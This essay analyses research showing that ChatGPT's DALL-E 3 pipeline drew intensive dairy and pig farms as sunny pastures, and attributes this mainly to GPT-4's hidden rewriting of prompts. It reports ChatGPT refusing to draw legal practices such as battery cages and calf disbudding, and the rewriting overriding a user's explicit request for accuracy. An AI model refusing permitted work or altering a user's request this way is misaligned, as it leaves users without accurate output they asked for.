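GPT-4 followed standing instructions from OpenAI when it expanded a short request into a longer description for DALL-E 3. In one such description, GPT-4 set the farm in a meadow. IBTimes UK quotes the opening: "Picture a vast field of lush, green grass under a clear blue sky".

A content filter checked the rewritten text before the image model used it, according to Microsoft's developer guide *What is prompt transformation?*. OpenAI also ran classifiers on the finished pictures and could block a picture before the user saw it.

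The researchers' claim that nobody told users about the rewriting is slightly overstated. OpenAI's product page said that ChatGPT would turn an idea into "tailored, detailed prompts" for DALL-E 3. The programmer Simon Willison published a description of the rewriting in October 2023 (*Now add a walrus*), and developers received the rewritten text with each picture. But users who expected more detailed prompts would have had little reason to suspect that ChatGPT might turn a request for an accurate picture into a request for a meadow.

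### Why OpenAI added the step

ChatGPT rewrote requests mainly because of how OpenAI had trained DALL-E 3, which Betker, Goh and colleagues explain in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023). Picture captions on the web are often useless for training an image model. One picture of a bathtub, for example, came with a text fragment about a plumbing shop. OpenAI therefore built a captioning model that described each training picture at length, including the background, colours and style. Its caption for the bathtub was several sentences about a luxurious bathroom with a "serene and relaxing ambiance".

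These machine-written captions made up 95% of DALL-E 3's training captions, and people wrote the other 5%. The model became good at following long descriptions, but image models tend to do badly with text unlike their training captions, and most people type only a few words. GPT-4 could expand those words into text that resembled the training captions.

Betker and colleagues tested prompt expansion on Drawbench, a set of awkward prompts such as "A bird scaring a scarecrow." A version of GPT-4 that can analyse images classified 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures as correct when they were made from the short prompts, and 81.0% when GPT-4 had expanded the prompts first. So expansion helped, at least for users who wanted a picture that matched an odd request.

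Rewriting can also make results worse. The Decoder reported on an experiment with 1,891 people in which researchers at UC Berkeley compared DALL-E 3 with its predecessor, DALL-E 2. People got better results from DALL-E 3, but automatic rewriting reduced its advantage by nearly 58%, probably because the rewriting didn't always serve what the user was trying to do. The farm requests are an extreme case of this.

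OpenAI also rewrote requests to enforce its rules. It removed the names of public figures, so a request for LeBron James as a jockey became one for "a professional basketball player". It also replaced brands with generic objects. A developer complained in the forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission* that a request for OpenAI's logo on a green background had become one for an emblem of "openness and artificial intelligence". The resulting picture was a green coin with a dollar sign.

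In early trials, DALL-E 3 drew mostly white, young and female people when the prompt didn't specify their appearance, so OpenAI also changed GPT-4's instructions to have it describe a more varied mix of people.

In its 2023 account of the model's risks, OpenAI warned that automatic changes to a request "may alter the meaning of the prompt" and could carry biases of their own. In one of its examples, the rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a request about tiny potato kings in a palace made of potatoes. However, the evaluations it lists concern race and gender, sexual imagery and public figures. None of them covers a farm with no people in it, so OpenAI could have run them all without noticing how the rewriting affected pictures of cows.

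### What GPT-4 had to do

OpenAI hasn't published the full rules for rewriting, but Betker and colleagues printed the instructions they gave GPT-4 for expanding captions. The instructions contain nothing about accuracy. Betker and colleagues told GPT-4 that it belonged to a team of bots and that its users wanted "detailed, amazing images". It had to make short prompts "extremely detailed and descriptive", in 15 to 80 words.

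The instructions also include worked examples, each with a request for an "imaginative" caption. In one, a man holding a sword becomes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, and the blade glows blue. In another, a frog playing dominoes is given a jacket, jeans and an elderly raccoon as an opponent. These captions suit someone who wants a fantasy picture, but they don't indicate to a language model that facts matter when the next question is about dairy farming.

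The Decoder also published a longer set of instructions that users had extracted from ChatGPT. By default, ChatGPT was to write four captions "as diverse as possible" for each request, translate descriptions into English, and avoid politicians and other public figures. The extracted text may be incomplete, and it was for the chat window, whereas the farm researchers used the API. The rules applied to the farm pictures may therefore have differed from both sets.

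### One request, before and after

The reality prompt for a dairy farm was a plain 16-word sentence. The study's first author showed a class one rewritten version of it, which was 95 words long. That is over the published limit of 80, so either GPT-4 didn't follow the limit or the API used different instructions.

GPT-4 began its rewrite with a request for "a typical dairy farm landscape during the daytime". "Typical" is a fair substitute for "most dairy farms", but GPT-4 dropped the words about accuracy and reality and added "landscape". That word almost guarantees that the cows will be shown outdoors, since people don't call the inside of a shed a landscape.

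The rest of the rewritten request surrounds the grazing Holsteins and the red barn with shade trees and rolling hills under a partly cloudy sky. The workers are men and women "with diverse ethnic backgrounds", a detail OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to add when a request left people unspecified. Their milking equipment is the only sign of a modern dairy, and GPT-4 apparently placed it on the grass instead of in a milking parlour.

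GPT-4 could very likely have written more realistic descriptions. It was trained on an enormous amount of text, and a user who asked it how American dairy cows live could have expected an answer that mentioned free-stall barns. DALL-E 3 can't look anything up, so the rewriting was the only step that could have added information about housing. A description of cows eating through headlocks would have met both the user's request and the instruction to add detail.

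Calm scenery also appeared in a rewritten request that wasn't about farms. In another forum thread, *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!*, a developer reports asking for "images of ducks" and finding that the rewritten text began with a request to visualise "a serene setting". This is a single anecdote, but it makes a special rule about livestock seem less necessary to explain the calm farm scenes.

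Some of the storybook look may have come from a separate setting. DALL-E 3 offered developers a "vivid" and a "natural" style, and according to OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, ChatGPT always used vivid. OpenAI recommended natural for subjects that should look more subdued or realistic. The researchers list their settings for size and quality but don't mention style, so they probably used the default, vivid. This might have made the grass greener, but it wouldn't have changed where the cows were.

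### Suppressing the rewriting

Developers couldn't switch the rewriting off. OpenAI's documentation, as a developer quotes it in *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, suggested the sentence that the farm researchers used. It begins "I NEED to test how the tool works with extremely simple prompts" and includes an instruction to add no detail and use the prompt "AS-IS". Microsoft recommended that developers compare results with and without this sentence to see what the rewriting does, which is in effect what the researchers did.

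These are the shares of classifiable pictures that showed the animals outdoors when the prompt named no country:

| Prompt | Dairy, no added sentence | Dairy, sentence added | Pigs, no added sentence | Pigs, sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 40% | 99% | 4% |
| Typical | 100% | 44% | 99% | 18% |
| Reality | 94% | 77% | 91% | 81% |

For the basic prompts, indoor scenes rose from none to 60% for dairy and from 1% to 96% for pigs. For the typical prompts, they rose to 56% for dairy and 82% for pigs. Chance can't explain differences this large between batches of about 100 pictures. Sheng and colleagues describe the new scenes as showing cows reaching their feed through metal headlocks and pigs behind metal railings on concrete floors. DALL-E 3 could draw such scenes, and did so when it received a user's short prompt unchanged.

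The last row is much less impressive. GPT-4 still rewrote some of the reality prompts despite the added sentence, so the 77% and 81% come from batches that include rewritten prompts. The fall for dairy is too large to attribute to chance, but the ten-point fall for pigs is borderline. We can't tell from either figure what DALL-E 3 would have drawn from the unaltered request.

The headline figure of 94% comes from the reality prompt, for which there is no clean comparison. The experiment gives strong evidence that rewriting produced the meadows for "A dairy farm" and "A typical dairy farm." It is reasonable to infer that rewriting also produced them for the reality prompt, since the system was the same and the one rewritten text shown is full of pasture.

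The sentence may have failed because of its wording. It is an instruction to leave "extremely simple prompts" alone. The reality prompt is a polite 16-word instruction that describes nothing visible except a dairy farm, and GPT-4 might well have treated that prompt as a task to carry out. For longer prompts, the forum post *Do you want DALLE3 to stick to your prompt* recommends a different sentence, which tells the system that the prompt already has full detail. The researchers used the version for simple prompts throughout.

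Assume that the reality requests GPT-4 left unrewritten gave the same mix of pictures as the unrewritten basic prompt, with 40% showing pasture, and that the rest gave the usual 94%. As a rough estimate, GPT-4 must then have left about 31% of the requests unrewritten to bring the total down to 77%, since 94 − (94 − 40) × 0.31 ≈ 77. The same calculation for pigs gives only about 11%. The true shares could be quite different, because the sentence might also have made GPT-4 write shorter or plainer descriptions without stopping it from rewriting the requests.

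The researchers recorded the text behind each picture and made their data public, so anyone could check this more reliably than with algebra by separating the reality pictures made from rewritten text from any that weren't and counting the barns in each group. That comparison would still be weaker than the one for basic prompts, because GPT-4 would have determined which requests went unchanged.

### Could the added sentence have changed the pictures itself?

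The experiment rests on the assumption that the sentence affected GPT-4 and never reached DALL-E 3. If DALL-E 3 had received words such as "test", "tool" and "extremely simple", they might have made its images plainer and more industrial, and the barns would be a side effect of the wording.

The instruction ends in a colon, and developers on OpenAI's forum put their own prompt after it. The researchers put the instruction after the prompt, as Microsoft also advised, so a request would read "A dairy farm." followed by the instruction, with nothing after the colon. This could have confused GPT-4, or GPT-4 could have passed the whole string along.

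The recorded text shows that it generally did neither. For the typical prompts that named no country, every recorded prompt was "A typical dairy farm" or "A typical pig farm", with the added sentence gone. The same was true of the basic and typical dairy prompts that named a country, apart from 1% of the typical German ones. GPT-4 had evidently acted on the instruction and removed it. Outsiders can't check the record, which is OpenAI's own report of what it sent to the image model, but the pictures changed about as expected if it was true.

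The researchers' small pilot with Stable Diffusion 3.5 offers another check. GPT-4 doesn't rewrite that model's prompts, so Stable Diffusion received the added sentence in full. GPT-4o's descriptions of the dairy pictures made with the reality prompt still commonly mentioned sunny days and green fields. This is modest support, because the pilot used a different image model and only ten pictures per prompt.

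*Human asymmetries in AI art* raises a more serious doubt. It reports that a very similar sentence, placed before the prompt, often failed to stop the rewriting. For example, ChatGPT rewrote "The doctor is examining the patient" to specify a South Asian female doctor and a Middle Eastern male patient. The researchers replaced 38 pictures because the rewriting had changed the sentence too much, but kept many others in which it had only added someone's ethnicity or gender.

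The two results are compatible. The sentences in that study were mostly about people, and OpenAI had specifically told GPT-4 to describe people in more varied terms. That rule didn't apply to "a pig farm", which has no people in it. The added sentence probably worked when GPT-4 would otherwise only have added scenery, and failed when a stronger instruction applied. It's therefore risky to assume that the sentence worked in any particular experiment, and the farm result is convincing because the prompts were recorded.

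Rewriting also makes the prompt longer and more flowery, and it puts the cows on grass. The researchers tested these changes only together, so they didn't show which one mattered. It was very likely the grass, but another batch of pictures, made from a long, cheerful description of cows in a free-stall barn, would have settled the question.

### Skewed training images

A rival explanation is that image models draw pasture because their training pictures show pasture. Thilo Hagendorff and three colleagues, including the philosopher Peter Singer, made this case in *Speciesist bias in AI* (2023), before DALL-E 3 came out. They looked at collections of photographs that developers use to train image-recognition programs, including ImageNet, and found that the farm animals in them were mostly roaming free outdoors.

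They also tested five image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture, and found them markedly worse at recognising farm animals in indoor housing than outdoors. A program trained on thousands of pictures of cows on grass may treat the grass as part of a cow's appearance, and then do badly when the background is concrete and steel. Hagendorff and his colleagues predicted that image generators trained on similar collections of pictures would put farm animals outdoors too.

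According to Sentient Media, the study also measured which words tend to occur near the names of farm animals, and found that "ugly" and "primitive" were closer than "intelligent" or "brave". That is evidence of prejudice in the text that AI systems learn from, but it doesn't particularly predict pictures of red barns and blue skies.

The farm researchers looked for a similar skew in captions that OpenAI had used to evaluate DALL-E 3. Of the 93 captions about cattle, 58 described pastoral scenes, six described cattle indoors, and 29 fit neither group. Among the captions that fit either group, 91% were pastoral, close to the 94% for the pictures.

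The resemblance is probably a coincidence. These captions come from MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and Betker and colleagues used them to test the finished model. They write that they didn't specifically train DALL-E 3 on the collection, though they hadn't checked for overlap with the training data. The farm researchers say the set has 8,000 captions, while Betker and colleagues say 4,096. The captions do show how people photograph cows, since most people see cattle from a road or footpath and few take a camera into a free-stall barn.

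We also can't infer much about the phrase "dairy farm" from photographs of cattle. Someone who uploads a photo of a cow on a hillside will probably label it "cow", while "dairy farm" may be more common on pictures from farming magazines, equipment makers and news reports, many of them taken indoors. A model trained on many pictures of cows on grass could therefore still learn to connect "dairy farm" with barns. This is a guess, but it would fit what DALL-E 3 did with the bare prompts.

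Stable Diffusion was the obvious model for testing the training-image explanation because it draws from the user's own words. Only two of the pilot's dairy pictures were too vague to classify as indoors or outdoors. Common phrases for the dairy pictures from the reality prompt included "lush green" and "sunny day", so a model that doesn't rewrite requests can also produce a meadow when someone asks for reality. The training pictures are the most likely cause of Stable Diffusion's meadows.

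Mint's *AI makes rewilding look tame* reports a similar pattern in another subject. Two geographers at the University of Aberdeen asked several chatbots, including Gemini and ChatGPT, for pictures of rewilded British landscapes, where natural processes have been allowed to return. Nearly all the pictures showed distant hills and a gentle valley in golden light, with ponies or deer but none of the scrub and decay of real rewilded land. The geographers traced this to the source material, such as the attractive photographs on rewilding projects' websites. Chatbots from different companies produced much the same scene, which suggests a shared cause. That could be the pictures they were trained on, although some of these systems may also rewrite prompts.

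### How both causes can act

For the basic pig prompt, 99% of the pictures were outdoors with rewriting and 4% without it, so nearly all the distortion came from GPT-4's description. DALL-E 3's own training pictures can explain little of it. If they had taught DALL-E 3 that pigs live in muddy fields, the prompt should have produced muddy fields even without rewriting.

Without the rewriting, 40% of the dairy pictures still showed pasture. Some of that may well come from training pictures that favour grass, though the share fell to 4% when the prompt named the United States. So DALL-E 3 was moderately biased towards pasture when the prompt named no country, and GPT-4's rewriting made pasture certain.

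GPT-4 also learned about farms from text written by people, and much of what people write about farms for a general audience is children's stories, tourism and advertising. If its instructions resembled the published ones, it then had to write imaginatively and in vivid detail. A two-word subject such as "dairy farm" doesn't specify a setting, so GPT-4 had to add one, and it added the familiar one. DALL-E 3 drew what GPT-4 described because OpenAI had built it to follow long descriptions closely.

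Skewed training data is therefore still a good explanation of the pastoral pictures, but the data that mattered most were probably GPT-4's. The experiment can't separate what GPT-4 had learned from what OpenAI told it to do, because the researchers couldn't see or change the instructions. An outsider could partly separate the two with little effort. Betker and colleagues' instructions are public, so one could replace the word "imaginative" with "accurate", give them to a language model with the same farm requests, and count how many descriptions still begin with a green field. If most do, the cause is what the language model learned about farming, but if most are now set inside a barn, the cause is the instructions.

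The fix would depend on whether the romanticised wording came from an instruction or from the language model's training. A developer can change an instruction in an afternoon, but retraining a model to describe dairy farming more realistically is slow and expensive. Newer ChatGPT image models may not rewrite requests in this way.

### The refusals

The researchers suggest that OpenAI might also have wanted to keep unpleasant farming practices out of its pictures, and they support this with two screenshots of ChatGPT refusing a request. IBTimes UK describes both as refusals from March 2024 to draw battery cages, the small wire cages in which many laying hens live. In the March 2025 preprint, only one fits that description. The other is from about November 2023 and concerns disbudding, the removal of a calf's horn buds before they grow.

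In the disbudding case, the user asked for a picture of the procedure "with anesthetic and analgesic", which is kinder than common practice. ChatGPT still declined, saying the subject was sensitive and might involve animal distress. After ChatGPT refused to draw battery cages, the user asked for "a chicken farm" and got an outdoor scene.

The screenshots are some evidence that ChatGPT's content rules applied to ordinary, legal farming practices. OpenAI lists refusals by ChatGPT among its safeguards, and a rule against depicting cruelty or injury could easily cover images of a cage or a hot iron on a calf's head. That would have inconvenienced a user who wanted to illustrate an article about egg production.

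Two conversations can't show how often this happened. Chatbots may answer the same request differently each time, and the preprint gives no count of attempts. It also includes no comparison with similar requests about other subjects, such as surgery on a dog, which would help to show whether ChatGPT treated farming differently. ChatGPT's stated reasons are weak evidence too, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a refusal without reporting the rule that caused it.

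Refusals are a poor explanation for the 94%. The farm requests mentioned nothing distressing, and OpenAI's filters let through plenty of pictures of pigs behind railings and on concrete. OpenAI could still have given GPT-4 a hidden rule to avoid such scenes when writing its descriptions. Only OpenAI could confirm that, but the examples of the sword, the frog and the ducks suggest that GPT-4 would have described meadows without such a rule.

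## Whether the pictures count as bias or disinformation

Sheng and colleagues accuse ChatGPT's image system of bias, disinformation, erasure and a "coded gaze". We can judge bias and erasure largely from the pictures, but disinformation is also a claim about what somebody at OpenAI intended, and pictures are poor evidence of that.

### Bias

Sheng and colleagues call a result biased if it meets three conditions: it departs from the truth, the error is systematic rather than random, and it tends to favour or discriminate against certain representations or ideologies. Their argument about the farm pictures then goes roughly like this:

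1. Most of the animals on the farms in question live indoors.
2. Nearly all the pictures show them outdoors.
3. The errors go the same way far too often for chance to explain them.
4. They favour one view of farming, the pastoral one, over another.
5. The pictures are therefore biased.

The second and third steps are secure. The fourth is needed because people don't call every systematic error bias. If a model always drew cows with five legs, few people would call it biased, because no view of farming involves five-legged cows. Many people do have a stake in the pastoral view. Truthdig's *The farm fantasies of ads for meat, milk and eggs* describes green fields, sunshine and blue skies as common features of marketing for animal products.

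The first step depends on the country, and it fails for dairy cows in New Zealand. By the same three conditions, DALL-E 3 was biased towards barns when it drew New Zealand dairy cows from the basic prompt *without* the rewriting. Sheng and colleagues report this mismatch but don't call it bias, though by their own definition they should. The mismatch is also a reason not to treat the unrewritten pictures as neutral.

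*Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) requires more than a systematic error. It defines a fairness bias as a departure from a normative standard that involves one of two kinds of harm. An allocation harm is the loss of something like a job or a loan, and a representational harm comes from depicting a group badly or leaving it out. Under that definition, a misleading picture of a farm counts as a fairness bias only if someone can say whom it harms. Sheng and colleagues' definition doesn't require a victim, so their charge of bias is easier to prove but less serious.

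### Is a farm picture only an illustration?

Someone who types "a farm" probably wants a recognisable picture of a farm rather than a statistically representative one. British road signs warn of some level crossings with a drawing of a steam engine, and drivers don't take it to mean that the trains still run on coal. A red barn and a few cows on grass may work in the same way. If so, the pictures for the basic prompt aren't wrong, because the user never asked a factual question.

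*Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (Ferreira, 2025) makes a related argument about pictures of people. It points out that a request for "a technology conference" has no correct mix of people unless it specifies a place and a time, since a conference in Silicon Valley would look different from one in Nairobi. A request for "a dairy farm" is just as open, because an accurate picture of a Wisconsin farm would be wrong for New Zealand.

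But Ferreira doesn't dismiss vague requests as a way to find bias. He had ChatGPT write 80 short scenes about pastors, judges, rappers and poets, and then illustrate them with DALL-E 3. All 40 pastors and judges were white men, while women and non-white people appeared mostly in the background. The complaint is about the pattern, which treats one group as the default and everyone else as an exception, rather than about any single picture. *From prompt engineering to prompt design* (Colombo, Niederer and De Gaetano, 2026) lists "ambiguous prompting" as a research method for studying bias. A vague prompt makes the system choose the missing details, and those choices show its defaults.

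The pictures for "A dairy farm" are therefore good evidence of a default, but not of a factual error. Evidence of an error has to come from the reality prompt, which explicitly asked for an image that accurately represented most dairy farms. The host of the first author's class talk writes in *guest speaker sky sheng* that one rewritten version "clearly goes against the spirit" of that request, and that seems right.

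The reality prompt that named the United States is a better test than the prompt behind the headline figure, because it specified both accuracy and a country. At least 90% of the resulting pictures still showed pasture.

How much the objection excuses a romanticised picture depends on what the user wants it for. A meadow is fine in a children's book, because a parent making a bedtime story about a lost calf has no use for headlocks and slatted floors. The Joop columnist on BNNVARA's website would probably still complain, since she thinks children's books help keep the romantic view of farming alive. But her complaint would be about children's books, as ChatGPT gave the parent what they wanted.

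A school report is a harder case. A 14-year-old writing about where milk comes from might type "a typical dairy farm" and paste the result under the heading "How cows live". Every classifiable picture for that prompt showed pasture. She didn't explicitly ask for accuracy, but "typical" comes close, and the heading presents the picture as fact. She is also unlikely to notice the mistake. In Mint's rewilding example, an image generator could produce a convincing picture only if the prompt listed species and habitats, so the user already had to know what rewilded land looked like. Similarly, the student would have to know the term "free-stall barn".

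She may also trust the picture more than she would trust a cartoon. *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) notes earlier findings that people see AI as rather objective. A reader who sees it that way is less likely to treat the meadow in the picture as decoration.

The objection fails completely for a news graphic. An editor who asks for an accurate picture to go with an article on dairy housing has ruled out a storybook scene, but would still have got pasture about 94% of the time. The picture would be wrong, though the editor would share the blame for using a generated picture where a photograph belongs.

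### Misinformation or disinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the reason it spreads, though some writers reserve the word for honest mistakes. Disinformation is a narrower term, which Sheng and colleagues define in the main text of the preprint as "the deliberate dissemination of false information". Although the preprint's abstract is milder than the dataset's, its discussion still says that the rewriting conveyed disinformation about how farm animals live.

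A picture by itself isn't true or false. It becomes misleading when offered as an answer to a factual question, as ChatGPT's pictures were with the reality prompt. "Misinformation" is a fair word for those pictures, at least where most of the animals live indoors. It is too strong for pictures from the basic prompt, unless the user then presents them as fact.

The farm pictures would count as disinformation only if someone at OpenAI knew they were false and chose to put them out anyway. Sheng and colleagues don't have evidence of this. Without access to OpenAI's rewriting rules, they say they "can only speculate" about why indoor farming disappears. They suggest that the people who tested the model for harmful output might have flagged routine practices such as tail docking as harm to animals, or that programmers might have judged such practices too disturbing for the public. IBTimes UK states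 that the study does not establish whether the bias was deliberate.

Sheng and colleagues are inconsistent about whether OpenAI intended this result. In the dataset's abstract, they write that a step meant to reduce bias "paradoxically erased" the reality of intensive farming. If the result was a paradox, OpenAI presumably didn't intend it, so it can't have been disinformation by the researchers' definition. Elsewhere in the preprint, they warn against "deliberately promoting pastoral scenes", which again assumes a decision that nobody has documented.

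The BNNVARA column goes further, arguing that the AI knows perfectly well what farms look like, because it draws barns when the rewriting is off, and that a hidden layer distorts the truth. The first claim is roughly right if "knows" means "can draw". But the fact that the AI can draw barns doesn't show that anyone chose to hide them, since general instructions to add attractive detail could have produced the meadows.

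When a dairy company prints a meadow on a milk carton, someone has chosen the image to sell milk. OpenAI doesn't sell milk and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about cows. It did have a commercial reason to produce pictures that people like, which would explain a general bias towards pretty images.

The available evidence therefore best supports the view that the misinformation about farms was an unintended side effect of prompt rewriting, which OpenAI added for other purposes. The company still bears some blame, because it had warned in 2023 that rewriting could change what a prompt meant. It knew about the general risk, even if nobody there had considered the effect on pictures of dairy barns.

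A hidden rule telling GPT-4 to avoid indoor farms would change this assessment, though the motive would still matter, because there is a reasonable case for shielding users from some images. Thilo Hagendorff, who had predicted that image generators would produce pastoral pictures, told Rachel Teng of Sentient Media that people would be traumatised if they saw slaughterhouses every time they searched for "farming". He thinks people need some "distancing mechanisms" to make sound ethical decisions. The article adds that these mechanisms can also hide factory farming altogether.

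His argument about slaughterhouses doesn't apply to a barn full of clean cows. DALL-E 3 could draw such a barn, so OpenAI had a way to be accurate without upsetting anyone. If ChatGPT refuses to draw battery cages, the user at least knows that something is missing, whereas a user who gets a meadow instead has no such warning. A rule that made this swap on purpose, even if it was well meant, would therefore be much closer to disinformation than a refusal is.

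### Erasure and the "coded gaze"

Erasure means leaving out a group or practice so consistently that viewers have little chance of learning it exists. It implies near-total absence, whereas bias can be a matter of degree. The word therefore fits the results for the basic and typical dairy prompts, where the classifiable pictures included no indoor scenes, better than those for the reality prompt, where about six pictures showed barns.

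Ferreira describes "selective omission" as a harm that can occur without intent, simply because a group rarely appears in the training data. In his account, the system leaves out the less powerful group and treats the dominant one as normal. Most of the farm pictures do the reverse, because they show exceptional ways of keeping the animals instead of the normal one.

This makes it unclear who the victim is. Sheng and colleagues write of "erasing marginalized groups" and give livestock farming as the example, which is odd because the industry's own advertising is full of meadows. Their better argument is that farmers could lose public trust when consumers discover how the animals really live. The animals are more natural candidates for a marginalised group. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, call them a profoundly "invisible group", morally and socially. The pictures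 do show the animals, but not the way most of them live.

"Coded gaze" is the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's term for how developers' priorities and blind spots end up in the systems they build. She found that face-detection software failed to register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. The phrase adapts "male gaze", a term for how a male-dominated society shows the world through men's eyes. Sheng and colleagues stress that a coded gaze can do harm "even if unintentional", so the lack of evidence about motives doesn't weaken this charge as it does the charge of disinformation.

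The term shifts attention from the pictures to the people who decided what to check. According to Sheng and colleagues, choosing which outside experts to consult, which data to filter and which biases to test for can introduce bias. AI companies mostly test their models for harm to people. For animals, they do little more than try to prevent explicit images of cruelty, and the pictures of meadows would all pass a test for that.

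In *Seen but overlooked*, Giersberg (2026) reports a complaint that AI ethics suffers from "conceptual bloating", in which people invent new terms for problems that existing terms already cover. "Coded gaze" is open to that complaint, since one can trace almost any fault in a system to somebody's priorities. But the term is useful here because OpenAI had worried about how its pictures represented people, and in the rewritten dairy prompt that the first author showed to a class, GPT-4 varied the workers' ethnic backgrounds in a scene that made no sense as a dairy.

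The word "coded" is the weak point. If GPT-4 repeated a popular view of farms from its training text, the developers failed to notice it rather than coding it in.

### Speciesism and the case for including animals

The philosopher Peter Singer defines speciesism as giving preference to the interests of members of one's own species. *The Speciesism Debate* recommends this definition because it leaves open whether the preference is wrong. Some writers define speciesism as unjustified, which assumes an answer to that question. Singer himself holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. This doesn't require equal treatment, since a starving cow and a starving person have the same interest in not going hungry but need different food.

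Jotautaitė and colleagues use a wider definition, discrimination based on species membership, which also covers treating a pig worse than a dog. They assume only that a language model's output follows a discriminatory pattern, not that the model has attitudes or intentions.

Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 18 models 1,009 speciesist statements, such as a remark about how soft a new pigskin jacket is. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but called only 37% morally wrong. In a separate test, models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They used euphemisms in 67% of cases for pigs, cows and chickens, compared with 12.7% for cats, dogs and dolphins. A picture of a meadow in place of a barn is arguably a visual euphemism. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise speciesism and that the problem is in how they evaluate it.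 Lack of ability wasn't the main reason DALL-E 3 romanticised farms either.

The argument for including animals in AI fairness starts from how rarely work on AI ethics discusses them. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, checked 77 university courses on AI or computer ethics and found that none discussed animals. Only seven of more than 200 papers and books discussed them, as did one of 72 statements of AI principles, issued by the Serbian government. They found far more discussion of the welfare of hypothetical conscious machines.

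Coghlan and colleagues list other statements, so the count of one may depend on how explicit a statement has to be. The first principle of the Montréal Declaration, developed in 2017, covers the well-being of "all sentient beings". The European Commission's 2019 guidelines asked developers to consider risks to animals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 left animals out, but a voluntary code of practice in 2025 gave risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of what companies should assess.

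The models have also improved somewhat. In *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (Nautilus, 2025), two writers recall that when they asked chatbots in 2023 about the ethics of a farmer who poisons his neighbour's livestock, the answers usually covered the harm to the neighbour and ignored the animals. By November 2025, ChatGPT listed the suffering of poisoned fish without prompting. The writers still see no effort to reduce bias against animals comparable to the work on bias against groups of people.

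Not everyone accepts the moral premise. As Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge, some views treat cognitive capacity as morally relevant, and on those views a preference for humans isn't necessarily speciesist. People may also have special duties to other people. A more practical objection is that society disagrees too much about animals for AI guidelines to include them. Coghlan and colleagues reject this objection, and Giersberg gives a good reason to do so. Although people dispute the moral status of animals, they broadly agree that animals' interests count for something, as the animal welfare laws of many countries show.

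The farm pictures are not obviously speciesist, since they show cows and pigs living better than most of them do, and prejudice doesn't usually take that form. They might count as speciesist if OpenAI would have corrected a similar error about people. The study didn't test this, but one could ask for an accurate picture of a crowded prison and check whether the rewriting made it look pleasant.

The charge of bias doesn't depend on the moral case for animals, since a person who gives animals no moral weight can still object to a false answer about where milk comes from. The moral case matters more when developers choose which errors to fix first, because a wrong picture of a steam engine does little harm, while a wrong picture of a pig farm may affect how people treat pigs.

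### Pleasing people and informing them

AI alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with what people want or value. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the farm pictures are, in one sense, well aligned, because people like the idea of animals living naturally and outdoors, and ChatGPT showed them that. But a picture that matches an ideal can still be inaccurate, and few people in this field can spot the mistake. Viewers may then believe that the welfare problem doesn't exist and have less reason to press for farms that match their values. Sheng and colleagues argue that this kind of alignment breaches the principles of transparency, responsibility, justice and fairness found in most AI regulations.

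The argument is persuasive about the danger but overstates how aligned the pictures are. A picture of cows on pasture doesn't give people who want cows to live on pasture what they want. At most, the pictures satisfied a wish for pleasant images. The user who asked for accuracy had expressed a different wish, so for that user the system was misaligned in the ordinary sense that it didn't do what the user asked.

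In his interview with Teng, Hagendorff says developers remove racism and sexism from AI models because they want to represent the world as it should be. With farm animals, he says, that ideal displaces "important information about the world as it is".

Sheng and colleagues' definition would also make it a bias to show an even mix of men and women when a user asks what most chief executives look like, because that too is a systematic departure from the truth. One can't consistently defend those pictures and condemn the ones of cows in meadows just because the first ideal seems more admirable. A better rule is to treat both subjects alike. When a request is vague, the system is free to choose, and there is a good case for varied pictures, including some of barns. But when a user asks for the facts, the pictures should be accurate.

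That rule still leaves out the many users who want a picture that is both pleasant and honest and haven't thought about the difference. Sheng and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no research had examined whether the public prefers AI to draw farms realistically or as pastoral scenes. A useful survey would show people a meadow and a barn, tell them what the picture was for and how most of the animals live, and then ask which one ChatGPT should have given them. Asking only which picture they like would not settle the question, since people would probably choose the meadow.

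## Effects on viewers and on later image models

Sheng and colleagues didn't show the pictures to members of the public, so their study gives no evidence about whether the pictures change what people believe about farming, what they buy or what they think of farmers.

Sheng and colleagues expect the pictures to influence viewers. They argue that most people know little about modern livestock farming and are therefore likely to accept the pictures as accurate. They cite research suggesting that AI-generated images can be particularly persuasive in public debate, but they know of no earlier work on how such images misrepresent farms. Most of the evidence on viewers therefore comes from surveys, photographs and farm visits. Von Keyserlingk co-wrote two of the more useful studies.

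### What people know and what they prefer

In *Brazilian Citizens*, Cardoso, von Keyserlingk and Hötzel (2017) questioned people at the airport in Florianópolis, in southern Brazil, about four routine dairy practices: separating a calf from its mother soon after birth, keeping milking cows in barns without pasture, killing some newborn male calves, and removing calves' horns without pain relief. The 296 people whose answers they used were largely unaware of these practices, and most opposed them. Nearly 90% had a university degree, so poor schooling doesn't explain the result.

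But people can be unaware that some cows never graze and still not believe in the storybook farm. The researchers also interviewed 40 people, one of whom called it "utopic, naive" to think that cows live as they do in advertisements or on a milk box. Another said everyone knows that dairy farming is "a real production line".

Canadians did a little better in a short quiz. For *What Difference Does a Visit Make?* (2016), Ventura, von Keyserlingk and colleagues surveyed 50 people who stopped at a university dairy farm during a food-themed bicycle tour. Before going in, 36 of them knew that farmers in British Columbia don't routinely tie up their cows. Thirty knew that some of the province's dairy cows have no access to pasture, but that was a true-or-false question, so guessing would have produced about 25 correct answers. Only 13 knew that calves are separated from their mothers on the day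 of birth, about as many as would have been right by guessing among the four answers offered.

When asked what came to mind about dairy farming, only four of the 50 people described it as idyllic or wholesome. Milk, cheese and ice cream were by far the most common associations. Many people may have no definite picture of a dairy farm.

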